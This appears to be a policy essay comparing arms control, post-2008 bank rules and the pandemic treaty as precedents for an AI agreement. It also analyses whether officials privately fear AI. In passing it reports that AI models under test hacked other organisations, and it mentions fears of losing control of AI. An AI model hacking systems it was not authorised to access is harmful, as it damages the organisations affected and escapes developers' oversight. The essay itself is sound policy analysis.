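By this test, Kissinger mostly changed tactics. In June 1972 he told members of Congress that limiting missile defences reduced the incentive to build more offensive missiles, an argument Wiesner might have made. He had not used this argument with Nixon in 1969, and he had privately admitted that the American proposals on defending missile sites had "no military rationale". He wanted throughout to restrain Soviet missiles, and the treaty became the best way to do it.

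Both countries' later actions also suggest that the treaty didn't change their aims. If each had built more missiles mainly to get through the other's defences, they should have slowed down once the treaty limited those defences in 1972. Instead both fitted multiple warheads to their missiles, and their long-range arsenals grew by thousands of warheads over the following decade. They had agreed that racing in defences was foolish, but each still wanted to be ahead, or at least not behind. Competition could likewise continue after an agreement on AI if both governments gave up one dangerous kind of system and put the savings into others.

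Earlier shocks may help explain why officials were willing to listen to scientists in 1964, but not why they agreed in 1972. In the early 1960s researchers at the RAND Corporation found no sign that Soviet military planners were interested in American ideas about arms control. Another scholar whom Adler cites noticed some change after the Cuban crisis. On the American side, Sputnik had brought scientists like Wiesner into the White House. Evangelista adds that the memory of the Second World War left Soviet leaders genuinely afraid of another. The shocks between 1964 and 1972 mostly hindered agreement. Vietnam gave Kosygin a reason to refuse talks, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them by more than a year.

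Evangelista doubts that the same method would work as well with China. Americans and Soviets rarely met outside official channels, so the scientists who did meet had something special to offer. Chinese and American scientists have far more contact, which may make any one meeting matter less. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have the same access to their leaders, and whether those leaders would overrule the security establishment on the scientists' advice. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but anyone who funds unofficial talks on AI needs to answer the same questions.

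### Thirty years

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against missiles, partly with weapons in space. He disliked the treaty, and his lawyers then reinterpreted it to allow more testing. The Soviet side now wanted to confine such work to laboratories. Nazarkin (2021) writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that the two countries had reversed their positions in the twenty years since the dialogue began. American experts who had negotiated the treaty helped to protect it. They attacked the new reading so effectively that it lost its intellectual respectability, as Burr puts it, and the Clinton administration dropped it.

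In June 1992 the first President Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to work on a joint system against missiles. That November the Russian arms-control specialist Alexander Savelyev (1992), in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, called for an end to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it stood in the way. The second President Bush took office in 2001 wanting a national defence, mainly against missiles that Iraq or North Korea might build. His advisers called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. They could say that the theory behind it, which concerned two huge arsenals, no longer fitted the danger, without having to refute it. The attacks of 11 September involved no missiles, but they strengthened the administration's belief that the country needed such a defence, though for a few weeks the need for Russian help against terrorism led it to postpone some tests.

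The United States left the treaty in June 2002. Vladimir Putin had defended the treaty as a source of stability, and on this point the Russian government still believed what American scientists had told Soviet scientists in the 1960s. In March 2018 he presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences, and said Russia had built them because the United States had withdrawn.

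## The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19: two worldwide shocks with different results

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences without a recent shock. The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic were shocks that reached every major power within months. Governments took a little over two years after the financial crisis to agree on rules that made banks change how they did business. They took more than five years to adopt a pandemic treaty after COVID-19 emerged, and in late 2026 no country could yet sign it. The pandemic killed far more people than the financial crisis, so something other than the size of the shock must explain the difference.

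### New rules for banks

In the years before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not repay them, and banks packaged the loans into securities that investors all over the world bought. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, nobody knew which bank would be next, so banks stopped lending to one another. On 29 September the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version.

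The G20 is a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil as well as the rich countries. Only its finance ministers and central bankers had met before the crisis. Its leaders first met in November 2008, in Washington. In April 2009 they turned a small existing forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which looks for dangers in the financial system and coordinates rules. By September 2009 they had made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation. The Basel Committee, where bank regulators from different countries had met since the 1970s, wrote the new bank rules, called Basel III, which came out in December 2010.

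The most important rule concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that its owners stand to lose. Under the old rules, a bank could have as little as 2 in shareholders' money for every 100 of loans and other assets, adjusted for risk. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5 and added a buffer of 2.5, for a total of 7, with more required of the largest banks. If assets of 100 lose 4 per cent of their value, a bank with capital of 2 becomes insolvent, while one with 7 still has 3.

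*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper on how a crisis could lead to AI rules, gives four reasons why the response to the 2008 financial crisis was so quick. All major economies suffered at once, officials understood how the panic spread, the institutions already existed, and emergency powers let a few officials act without the usual approvals.

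The first two reasons need qualifying. Chinese and Canadian banks came through without failures. China suffered mainly because its exports collapsed, and about 20 million migrant workers lost their jobs. The cause of the crisis was also more disputed than it now seems. The commission that Congress appointed to investigate it split in 2011, largely along party lines, over what caused it. But regulators could agree that banks had held too little capital, and Basel III required no agreement beyond that. Germany's finance minister also blamed America for the crisis in a speech to his parliament in September 2008. The American government didn't seriously dispute where the crisis had started, and nobody made an apology or compensation a condition of working together.

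Emergency powers explain the bank rescues better than they explain Basel III, which took 27 months. Basel III probably moved quickly because it isn't a treaty. Neither the Basel Committee nor the FSB has any legal authority. Regulators agreed on a text and each country then wrote it into its own rules, without waiting for a set number of parliaments to ratify it. Basel III scores only 3 on the scale of outcomes, yet it restricted a rich and powerful industry far more than the binding Chernobyl conventions restricted anyone. The committee also reviews how its members apply the rules, and in 2014 it found the European Union's version "materially non-compliant".

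Governments also had a reason to want common rules. A country that raised capital requirements alone would make its financial system safer, but its banks might lose business to foreign competitors, so each country had more reason to act if the others did too. The same could be true of limits on competing AI companies. But regulators were already inspecting banks, and governments did not fear that making banks safer could cause them to lose a war.

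The reforms were incomplete. Hedge funds, money market funds and other firms outside the banking system faced lighter rules, and in March 2020 central banks had to step in when many of those funds rushed to sell. A proposal for an international levy on banks failed at the G20's Toronto summit in 2010. Canada, whose banks had needed no bailout, led the opposition, which suggests that agreement on the reforms would have been much harder if more countries had escaped the worst of the crisis. Interest in reform also faded. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized American banks, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023.

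Poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis also had little influence on the remedies, although China, India and Brazil gained seats on the FSB and the Basel Committee in 2009. Wilkinson and colleagues think this helped to entrench inequalities that persist today. Limited participation probably also made agreement faster, since a few dozen regulators can settle a text more easily than 190 governments.

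### SARS and the duty to report

Governments had already written new rules after an earlier coronavirus outbreak. SARS, a severe pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until the following February. That month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April a retired army surgeon told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had many more SARS patients than the government admitted, and the government dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Health workers stopped the outbreak by July, after SARS had infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 of them.

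China had broken no international rule by keeping quiet. The International Health Regulations at the time required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, but work on it had moved slowly. SARS, followed by a new wave of deadly bird flu, prompted them to finish it. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect two years later.

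Under the 2005 regulations, a government that assesses an event as a possible international emergency must report it to WHO within 24 hours. WHO may also use information from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, and ask the government to confirm it. WHO's director-general can declare an emergency even if the country concerned objects.

Much as after Chernobyl, a government's silence exposed a gap in the law, a proposal to fill it already existed, and the remedy was a duty to report, which placed little burden on states. The regulations rate a 4 on the scale of outcomes. The origin of SARS was also not disputed for long, because within months scientists found a closely related virus in civets at a Guangdong market.

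The regulations have no penalties, and they worked poorly when the next coronavirus appeared. WHO learned of the first cases of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. China first confirmed publicly on 20 January that the disease spread between people. WHO declared an emergency ten days later, and many governments did little for another month.

### What the pandemic did to cooperation

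WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a later estimate of 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Their first test is shared harm. Every major power lost people and output, so by that test COVID-19 should have produced at least as much cooperation as the financial crisis.

The dispute over the virus's origin was one obstacle. Many of the first known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, but the city also has a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan. Within weeks President Trump said he had seen evidence that it came from the laboratory. When Australia called for an independent inquiry, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley.

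A joint team of Chinese and international scientists reported in March 2021 that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely" to have started the pandemic. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the question was still open and that the team had struggled to get raw data. China refused a second study on WHO's terms. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not handed over the records the group had requested. American intelligence agencies remained divided, and most held their views with low confidence.

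People who disagree about the cause of a disaster will disagree about the remedy. Governments should regulate the wildlife trade if the virus came from a market, and research if it came from a laboratory. Financial regulators had a remedy that suited several explanations of the crisis. Pandemic negotiators also had remedies like this, such as faster reporting and more vaccine factories, but an investigation into the virus's origin could have led others to hold China's government responsible for millions of deaths. That gave it a strong reason to withhold evidence, whether or not it knew where the virus came from.

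In the scramble for vaccines, rich countries signed contracts for most of the early supply, and Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. WHO and its partners had set up COVAX to share doses between countries, but it relied heavily on a factory in India. When India's own cases soared in spring 2021, the country held back exports. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments were understandably protecting their own voters, but poorer countries still resented it when they negotiated the pandemic treaty.

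Hostility between the United States and China slowed the diplomatic response to COVID-19. The UN Security Council took until July 2020 to call for a ceasefire in the world's wars during the pandemic because the two countries disagreed over whether the text should mention WHO. Yet finance officials managed the economic response well. In March 2020 the US Federal Reserve made dollars available to 14 foreign central banks, using arrangements it had developed in the 2008 crisis. China's central bank was not among them, so hostility may have mattered less in the economic response. But the Federal Reserve could also act on its own authority and create the money it lent, whereas WHO could only advise, and most governments ignored its early advice against closing borders.

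### A treaty nobody can sign yet

WHO's members set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, and it held 13 formal rounds, according to IISD (2025). The United States stopped taking part at the start of 2025, after Trump returned to office and announced that it would leave WHO. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025) reports that some observers thought its absence might have helped make the other delegations more constructive. Negotiators finished the text on 16 April. In a committee vote in May, 124 countries supported it and none opposed it. Eleven abstained, and Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Russia, Iran, Israel and Italy among them. The assembly adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May. UN Geneva (2025) reported that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, said in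 a video message that "we're not going to participate in that".

The World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) contains few firm obligations. Each country must strengthen its surveillance and prevention, but "taking into account its national circumstances" and "subject to the availability of resources". Its members are to adopt non-binding guidelines on how to do this. The agreement sets no penalties and states that WHO cannot order a country to change its laws, close its borders or impose a lockdown.

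Under one of the agreement's few concrete promises, countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that joined the system would set aside 20 per cent of their production of vaccines and medicines for WHO during a pandemic, half of it free and half at affordable prices. Negotiators could not agree on the details, so they left them for an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex.

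The annex was due in May 2026. Countries with large drug industries mostly want quick, unrestricted access to samples and data, while many poorer countries want guaranteed benefits in return. The African countries have proposed that samples and data stay under national or regional control, and that manufacturers sign a contract with WHO before getting access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan responded to the argument that companies can often find genetic sequences elsewhere by saying that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". In September delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

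A ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 without a deal, though the Brazilian co-chair said there had been considerable progress. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that more rounds will follow in January, February and March, and that the new target is the assembly of May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

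### Research that could start a pandemic

The pandemic might have led governments to limit experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The risk of a laboratory leak was clear whatever the origin of COVID-19, because SARS had escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The Beijing leak killed a researcher's mother.

National governments did tighten some rules. A Chinese biosecurity law that took effect in 2021 sorts laboratories and research by risk. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China and other countries, and suspended funding for them in the United States until officials had written a new policy. This was partly a return to the policy of 2014 to 2017, before COVID-19, when the United States stopped funding some of these experiments because scientists objected to the risk and government laboratories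 had a series of accidents.

International rules changed very little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons, but it allows research for peaceful purposes and has no inspectors. The Pandemic Agreement mentions laboratory safety in a few short clauses on national plans, laboratories and research. These refer countries to existing rules and standards and set no new ones. The suspicion around Wuhan probably made stronger rules harder to propose, since China could take them as an accusation. The US government was not neutral either, because it had paid for some of the bat coronavirus research there.

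### Does COVID-19 refute the shock route?

COVID-19 fits the definition of a focusing event, and it killed millions of people in every part of the world. If that did not lead governments to accept firm limits, it is hard to see why an AI incident would.

| | SARS | Financial crisis | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 774 deaths | A worldwide recession | At least 15 million deaths |
| Dispute over the cause | Brief | Real, but the remedy did not depend on it | Severe and unresolved |
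| Main remedy | Prompt reporting | More capital in banks | Sharing pathogens, vaccines and technology |
| Main new rules | Binding regulations after two years | Non-binding standards after two years, which countries made law | Amended regulations after four years; a treaty after five, not yet open for signature |

The reply is that COVID-19 produced some law in very bad political conditions. A comment quoted in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* calls the treaty "a spot of light in an otherwise dark geopolitical environment". The treaty is unsigned, so the assembly's 2024 amendments to the health regulations are better evidence. They added a higher level of alert for pandemics and a committee to promote compliance. As Greenup and colleagues note, the amendments were due to take effect for most countries in September 2025, without waiting for any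 annex. It is hard to believe that governments would have agreed to either text without the pandemic.

COVID-19 shows that even a very large shock is not enough by itself to produce binding rules. SARS killed a tiny fraction as many people but led to binding rules in half the time, because governments only had to promise to report outbreaks. After COVID-19, the main dispute was over who would get vaccines and who would profit from them, and the pandemic had shown everyone how valuable vaccines were.

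The reply also leaves out the United States' withdrawal from WHO. Trump's order of January 2025 gave WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic" as a reason for leaving, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government also rejected the amended health regulations. So the pandemic led other countries to write new rules, but it also helped drive the United States out of the organisation that oversees them.

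## Why officials may keep their assessment of the risk private

Historians can compare what Kissinger told Congress about missile defences with his private advice to Nixon because the American government has opened its files. Nobody can make that comparison for AI yet, so outsiders have to judge how seriously Washington and Beijing take the danger mostly from what officials say in public. People who campaign for limits on AI often claim that officials are much more worried in private. If the campaigners are right, the two governments may be closer to acting than they look.

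### Reasons to say less

Fear of ridicule is the most obvious reason. Most people first met the idea of machines turning on their makers in films, and officials depend on a reputation for sound judgment. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection of public statements compiled by campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, quotes one politician who took care to say that AI as clever as people was "very far from science fiction".

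The career of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who lectured Kosygin on missile defences, illustrates most of the other reasons. During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy accused Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in nuclear missiles. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara*, McNamara recalled that it took him about three weeks in office to discover that the United States was ahead. The day after he told reporters this, the Republican leader in the Senate called the election a fraud and wanted it held again. McNamara's statement was true, but it embarrassed his president and party. American officials who speak about AI also have to consider their president and party, and Trump's public statements on the danger changed several times in 2026.

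Employers can also punish officials for doubts that never become public. By 1967 McNamara suspected that bombing North Vietnam was not working and wanted to negotiate a way out of the war. Johnson complained privately that McNamara had gone soft, and suspected him of encouraging Robert Kennedy to run for president. McNamara left the Pentagon soon afterwards, and History News Network's *Rethinking 'McNamara's War'* concludes that Johnson fired him.

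Officials may also be unable to reveal their evidence. Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, partly because of photographs from secret flights, but he would not publish them. Officials now learn about new AI models in confidence too. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed a House committee on their latest models and the risk to the computer systems that run critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI held several other briefings for Congress and the White House that week. An official alarmed by such a briefing can say so but may not be free to explain why, which makes the warning easy to dismiss.

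Economic officials have to consider that a warning can itself do damage. A regulator who says that a bank looks weak may start a run on it, and a treasury secretary who called advanced AI uncontrollable could send share prices down. No official is known to have kept quiet about AI for this reason. The closest parallel in McNamara's career concerned the budget. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* (Basha i Novosejt, 2019) describes how he hid the true cost of escalation in Vietnam in 1965, when Johnson was putting his social programmes ahead of fiscal discipline.

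Finally, a government that admits it is afraid may get a worse deal. If American negotiators said they expected superintelligence to escape human control, their Chinese counterparts might conclude that the United States would stop building it anyway and that China did not have to offer anything in return. Admitting fear can also weaken a military threat, which deters only if the other side believes it, and McNamara kept his longest silence for this reason.

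### McNamara's advice to two presidents

When McNamara took office in 1961, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe even if the invaders had used none. This was cheaper than keeping armies large enough to stop them. McNamara reasoned that the Soviet Union would reply with nuclear weapons of its own, so NATO would destroy the countries it existed to defend. By his account he reached this conclusion within months, and late in 1961 he told Kennedy privately that NATO should never be the first to use nuclear weapons. After Kennedy's death he told Johnson the same.

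In public, McNamara proposed a more limited change. In the spring of 1962 he suggested that NATO should resist an invasion with conventional forces for as long as it could and keep nuclear weapons as a last resort. This policy, called flexible response, made first use of nuclear weapons less likely but kept the threat of it. The allies debated even this for five years. Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power* (1993) describes Europeans as calling loudly for displays of American nuclear willpower while being "privately terrified" of a nuclear war. Americans and Europeans seem to have been hiding much the same fear from each other.

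McNamara left the Pentagon in 1968 and ran the World Bank until 1981. The next year, he and three other former officials asked NATO to consider renouncing first use of nuclear weapons in *Nuclear weapons and the Atlantic Alliance* (Bundy, Kennan and colleagues, 1982), but he did not reveal that he had held this view in office. He disclosed it in autumn 1983 in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Military role of nuclear weapons*. *The Military Role of Nuclear Weapons* (Bellizzi, 2013), a digest of that article, quotes his advice to the two presidents he served "that they never initiate, under any circumstances, the use of nuclear weapons".

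His memoir, *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995), adds that he believed both presidents had accepted the advice. He explained that none of the three could say so because it was "contrary to established NATO policy". If they had, the Soviet Union would have learned that the threat was a bluff, and West Germany would have learned that its main protection did not exist. By 1983 he thought the secret was protecting very little, since leaders on both sides had made it plain that they considered starting a nuclear war unacceptable, and he argued that a threat no one believed could not be a credible deterrent.

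A tape from 9 May 1963 complicates McNamara's account. Kennedy's advisers were discussing whether to promise to defend India against China, and McNamara said that stopping a large Chinese attack would require nuclear weapons, and that this was preferable to sending large numbers of American soldiers. Rediff's *JFK advisors had warned about defending India* (2005), an Associated Press report, quotes him. He began by saying what he thought General Maxwell Taylor was implying, so he may have been describing Taylor's view rather than his own. China also had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and in his later interview McNamara based his rule on the danger of attacking a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But in 1983 he had written that the rule applied "under any circumstances". According to the minutes of the same meeting, Kennedy also said that the United States would "obviously"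 use nuclear weapons if Western Europe were overrun, which is hard to reconcile with his having accepted McNamara's advice.

Other records partly support McNamara's account. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* notes that in 1961 the White House wanted the government to consider making nuclear weapons more of a last resort than defence officials had proposed. McNamara probably did give advice of this kind, though perhaps in less absolute terms than he remembered. If he remembered correctly, Soviet planners spent years preparing for a nuclear attack that two American presidents had privately decided never to order.

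### Ten officials

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran uses such silences to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later he had fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that Iranians who wanted the Shah gone had hidden their views while the opposition looked weak, so nobody knew how many of them there were. This concealment, called preference falsification, misled the government's opponents as much as the government itself.

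In Kuran's model each person weighs reputation against integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public, and siding with a group pays better as the group grows. Integrity is the discomfort of saying something one doesn't believe. A person whose private preference is *x* and who publicly declares *y* gets

*R(y) + N(y | x)*,

where *R* is the value of the reputation and *N* the value of being honest, which falls as *y* moves away from *x*. Kuran leaves out any hope of changing the outcome, because one voice among millions hardly affects it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of company they need before they will speak. Strong private convictions lower it and harsh punishments raise it.

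The exact spread of thresholds matters a great deal. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows this with an imaginary crowd of a hundred people deciding whether to riot, and the example applies equally to ten officials deciding whether to say AI is dangerous.

| | Number of others who must speak first, for each official | Officials who speak |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
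| The second official grows more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| After a minor incident | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

Suppose ten officials will each speak only after a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second official gets a stricter boss and wants two others to go first, the first official speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Nine officials stay silent, although none of them has changed their mind about AI.

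Then a minor incident, perhaps an AI system breaking into a company's network and doing little harm, makes the subject slightly less embarrassing. Every threshold falls by one except the first official's, which was already zero. The first official speaks, two more follow, and those three are enough for the next two. Soon all ten have spoken. A journalist would probably write that the incident had changed their minds, although they had already held the same view in private.

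A different group of ten officials might react quite differently to the same incident. Suppose one is worried about AI and speaks at once, while the other nine see no danger and would warn of one only if all the others already had. Each of the nine then has a threshold of 9. The incident lowers their thresholds to 8, but still only one official speaks. Before the incident, one official in each group had spoken publicly, so an observer counting public statements could not have told the groups apart.

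Hidden belief can connect the gradual route to the shock route. Years of briefings, papers and unofficial meetings may change what officials privately think while their public statements stay the same. A shock then makes it safer to speak, and each statement makes the next one safer. In Kuran's model, a shift in private preferences can prepare a revolution but cannot start one alone. A sudden rise in the opposition's expected support can start one, but only if enough people privately want change. In one of his diagrams, everyone joins the opposition once people expect more than 20 per cent to support it, while in another no rise in expectations has any lasting effect. On this view, the effect of an AI incident depends less on its size than on what officials already believed.

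The theory seemed to do well at first. Communist governments across Eastern Europe collapsed in the year that Kuran published it, again to general surprise, and *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) explains their fall in the same way. But the theory is easier to apply after an event than before. It can explain a flood of statements after a shock by saying that people had been hiding their views, and the lack of one by saying that they weren't ready. Kuran points out that once a revolution has happened, writers find signs of it everywhere and call it inevitable. Historians of a future AI agreement will probably treat officials' earlier private remarks of worry the same way.

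Officials also differ from Kuran's crowds because there are few of them, and one president can have more influence than the other nine officials together. If officials in Washington voice concern about AI one after another, those in Beijing won't necessarily follow. Their thresholds for speaking out might even rise if worrying about AI came to look like an American cause.

### Misjudging what others believe

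In Kuran's model, people respond to how many others they expect to agree with them, and those expectations may be wrong. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) measures such errors for climate change, using six surveys from 2014 to 2016 that covered the American and Chinese publics, 1,054 scholars of international relations and 106 congressional staff members.

They asked the congressional staff whether the government should regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and how many Americans would agree. Those who supported regulation guessed higher than those who opposed it, since people tend to assume that others think like them. But both groups guessed too low, even though these were chiefs of staff and policy advisers whose jobs depend partly on knowing what voters want, and pollsters had been measuring opinion on the climate for years.

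The American and Chinese publics underestimated concern about climate change, both at home and in the other country. Researchers told a random group of Americans that 98 per cent of Chinese people believed the world was warming. Their support for a climate agreement between the two countries rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10, partly because they then expected more Chinese people to think that China would keep its promises. The effect was small, and information like this would probably not change a government's position by itself.

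The surveys show that policy professionals misjudge the public, but nobody appears to have measured whether officials also misjudge one another about AI. It would be surprising if they didn't, because congressional staff misjudge voters even though pollsters question them constantly, and nobody has asked the staff's colleagues about their private fears. A politician who expects voters to laugh at worries about AI may also be misreading them. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many of them may have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes rather than loss of control.

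If officials do underestimate each other's concern, a trustworthy survey of their views could have some of the same effect as a shock, without hurting anyone.

### Signs of private worry in Washington

Many of the reports that American officials are privately alarmed come from Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says he has talked to various elected officials since mid-2023. At one dinner, guests concerned about AI brought up terrorists using it to build weapons. A sitting elected official replied that he feared something much worse, that AI systems might improve themselves until they became superintelligent and wiped out humanity. He thought this could happen within three years.

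If Soares's account is accurate, the campaigners were falsifying their preferences too. They raised terrorism because it seemed a respectable worry, but the official's concerns already went further. Soares also says that various officials in Washington agree with him but cannot do much unless far more of their colleagues join in, which closely resembles having a high threshold.

Several former officials praised the book under their own names, including Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council. People who have left office risk less by speaking, as McNamara did in 1983. But authors and publishers collect praise to sell books, and even among the people they quoted, not everyone was convinced. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction, though he acknowledged that this might be "a failure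 of imagination on my part".

Sitting members of Congress have also become more open about the subject. In June 2025 a House committee on competition with China heard testimony about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes several members. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that no AI from either country "should be released until we know it's safe". Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". At the time, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate later dropped.

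Members of another House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics in April 2026, while most of Congress was busy with surveillance powers and the war with Iran. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time. Others asked about pornographic fakes, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts. The meeting wasn't secret, and a news report reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) names everyone, so the meeting is evidence of what members will say when few people are watching. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a more private, hour-long briefing for that September, at which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two others would speak to senators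 of both parties, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (The Next Web, 2026).

Most members of Congress had said little about AGI by the start of 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis published in January 2026, used the AI model Claude to collect and score members' public statements. It found that about 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously, and at least one of them worried only about losing the race to build it. It found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.

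More of them spoke up that summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that models they were testing had hacked other organisations. In August the office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) sent the Speaker of the House a letter requesting immediate hearings with the heads of the biggest AI companies. By September politicians of both parties were proposing new rules amid fears that developers might lose control of their models, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Casar and Sanders wanted to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

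Kuran's theory would predict this if many members had already been worried. We would also expect it if they had just learned something new or noticed that an election was two months away. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what they thought in June.

Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. The closest thing to a secret ballot on AI is a survey of 111 national security experts, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that more than half thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe equaled or exceeded the most they would accept for global leadership in AI. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, also from the institute, reports that most expected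 something like AGI within a few years.

The wording "at or above" groups people who find the risk barely acceptable with people who find it too high. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the survey, and 111 people cannot represent the whole profession. Their answers are still better evidence than an anecdote. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57 per cent of the aides surveyed favoured combining federal and state regulation of AI. That result shows which levels of government they want to regulate AI, but very little about how dangerous they think it is.

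### Why the reports may mislead

Nobody who wasn't at the dinner can check Soares's story about it. He doesn't name the official, and if he did, the official could deny it. His account may well be accurate, but there are good reasons to doubt that such stories are representative of officials in Washington.

Officials who agree to discuss human extinction are probably more worried about it than those who decline. Politicians are also good at making visitors feel understood. An official loses nothing by telling a campaigner "I share your concerns", and saying it may win an ally or at least end the meeting pleasantly. Campaigners then remember the officials who agreed with them more clearly than those who changed the subject.

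Campaigners have their own reasons to repeat such stories. Donors and recruits are more willing to help a cause that seems to be winning. And if the threshold theory is right, officials may speak up if they are told that their colleagues secretly agree, so a campaigner who believes the theory has a motive to exaggerate. Repeating the claim could help make it true later, even if it is false now.

The campaigners' own collection of quotations contains a small example, in which a politician says that artificial superintelligence "is one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Transformer's fuller version shows that Representative Jill Tokuda was telling a witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony "makes clear" that this is so. Tokuda seems to have accepted his view, and she asked serious questions about loss of control. But without the opening words, her response to Beall reads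 as a belief she held before he testified.

An official's silence can also be honest. Experts still disagree about loss of control, and an official who is unsure is not hiding a belief. At the April roundtable Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he wanted the government to pay for more safety research. Many officials may agree with him. Most of the 151 members with nothing on record about AI had probably not thought about it much, since Congress deals with hundreds of subjects and few members specialise in AI.

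Preference falsification can also lead officials to exaggerate their concern. Only 17 per cent of Americans in the Annenberg survey expected AI to be good for the country, so a politician who privately thinks the danger is overblown now has a reason to sound worried, particularly before an election. The rise in alarmed statements during 2026 could therefore overstate how worried members are.

Even real private worry may not change policy. McNamara privately rejected the first use of nuclear weapons, and by his account so did two presidents, but NATO kept threatening it. An official who fears superintelligence may still vote to build it faster because they believe China will build it otherwise.

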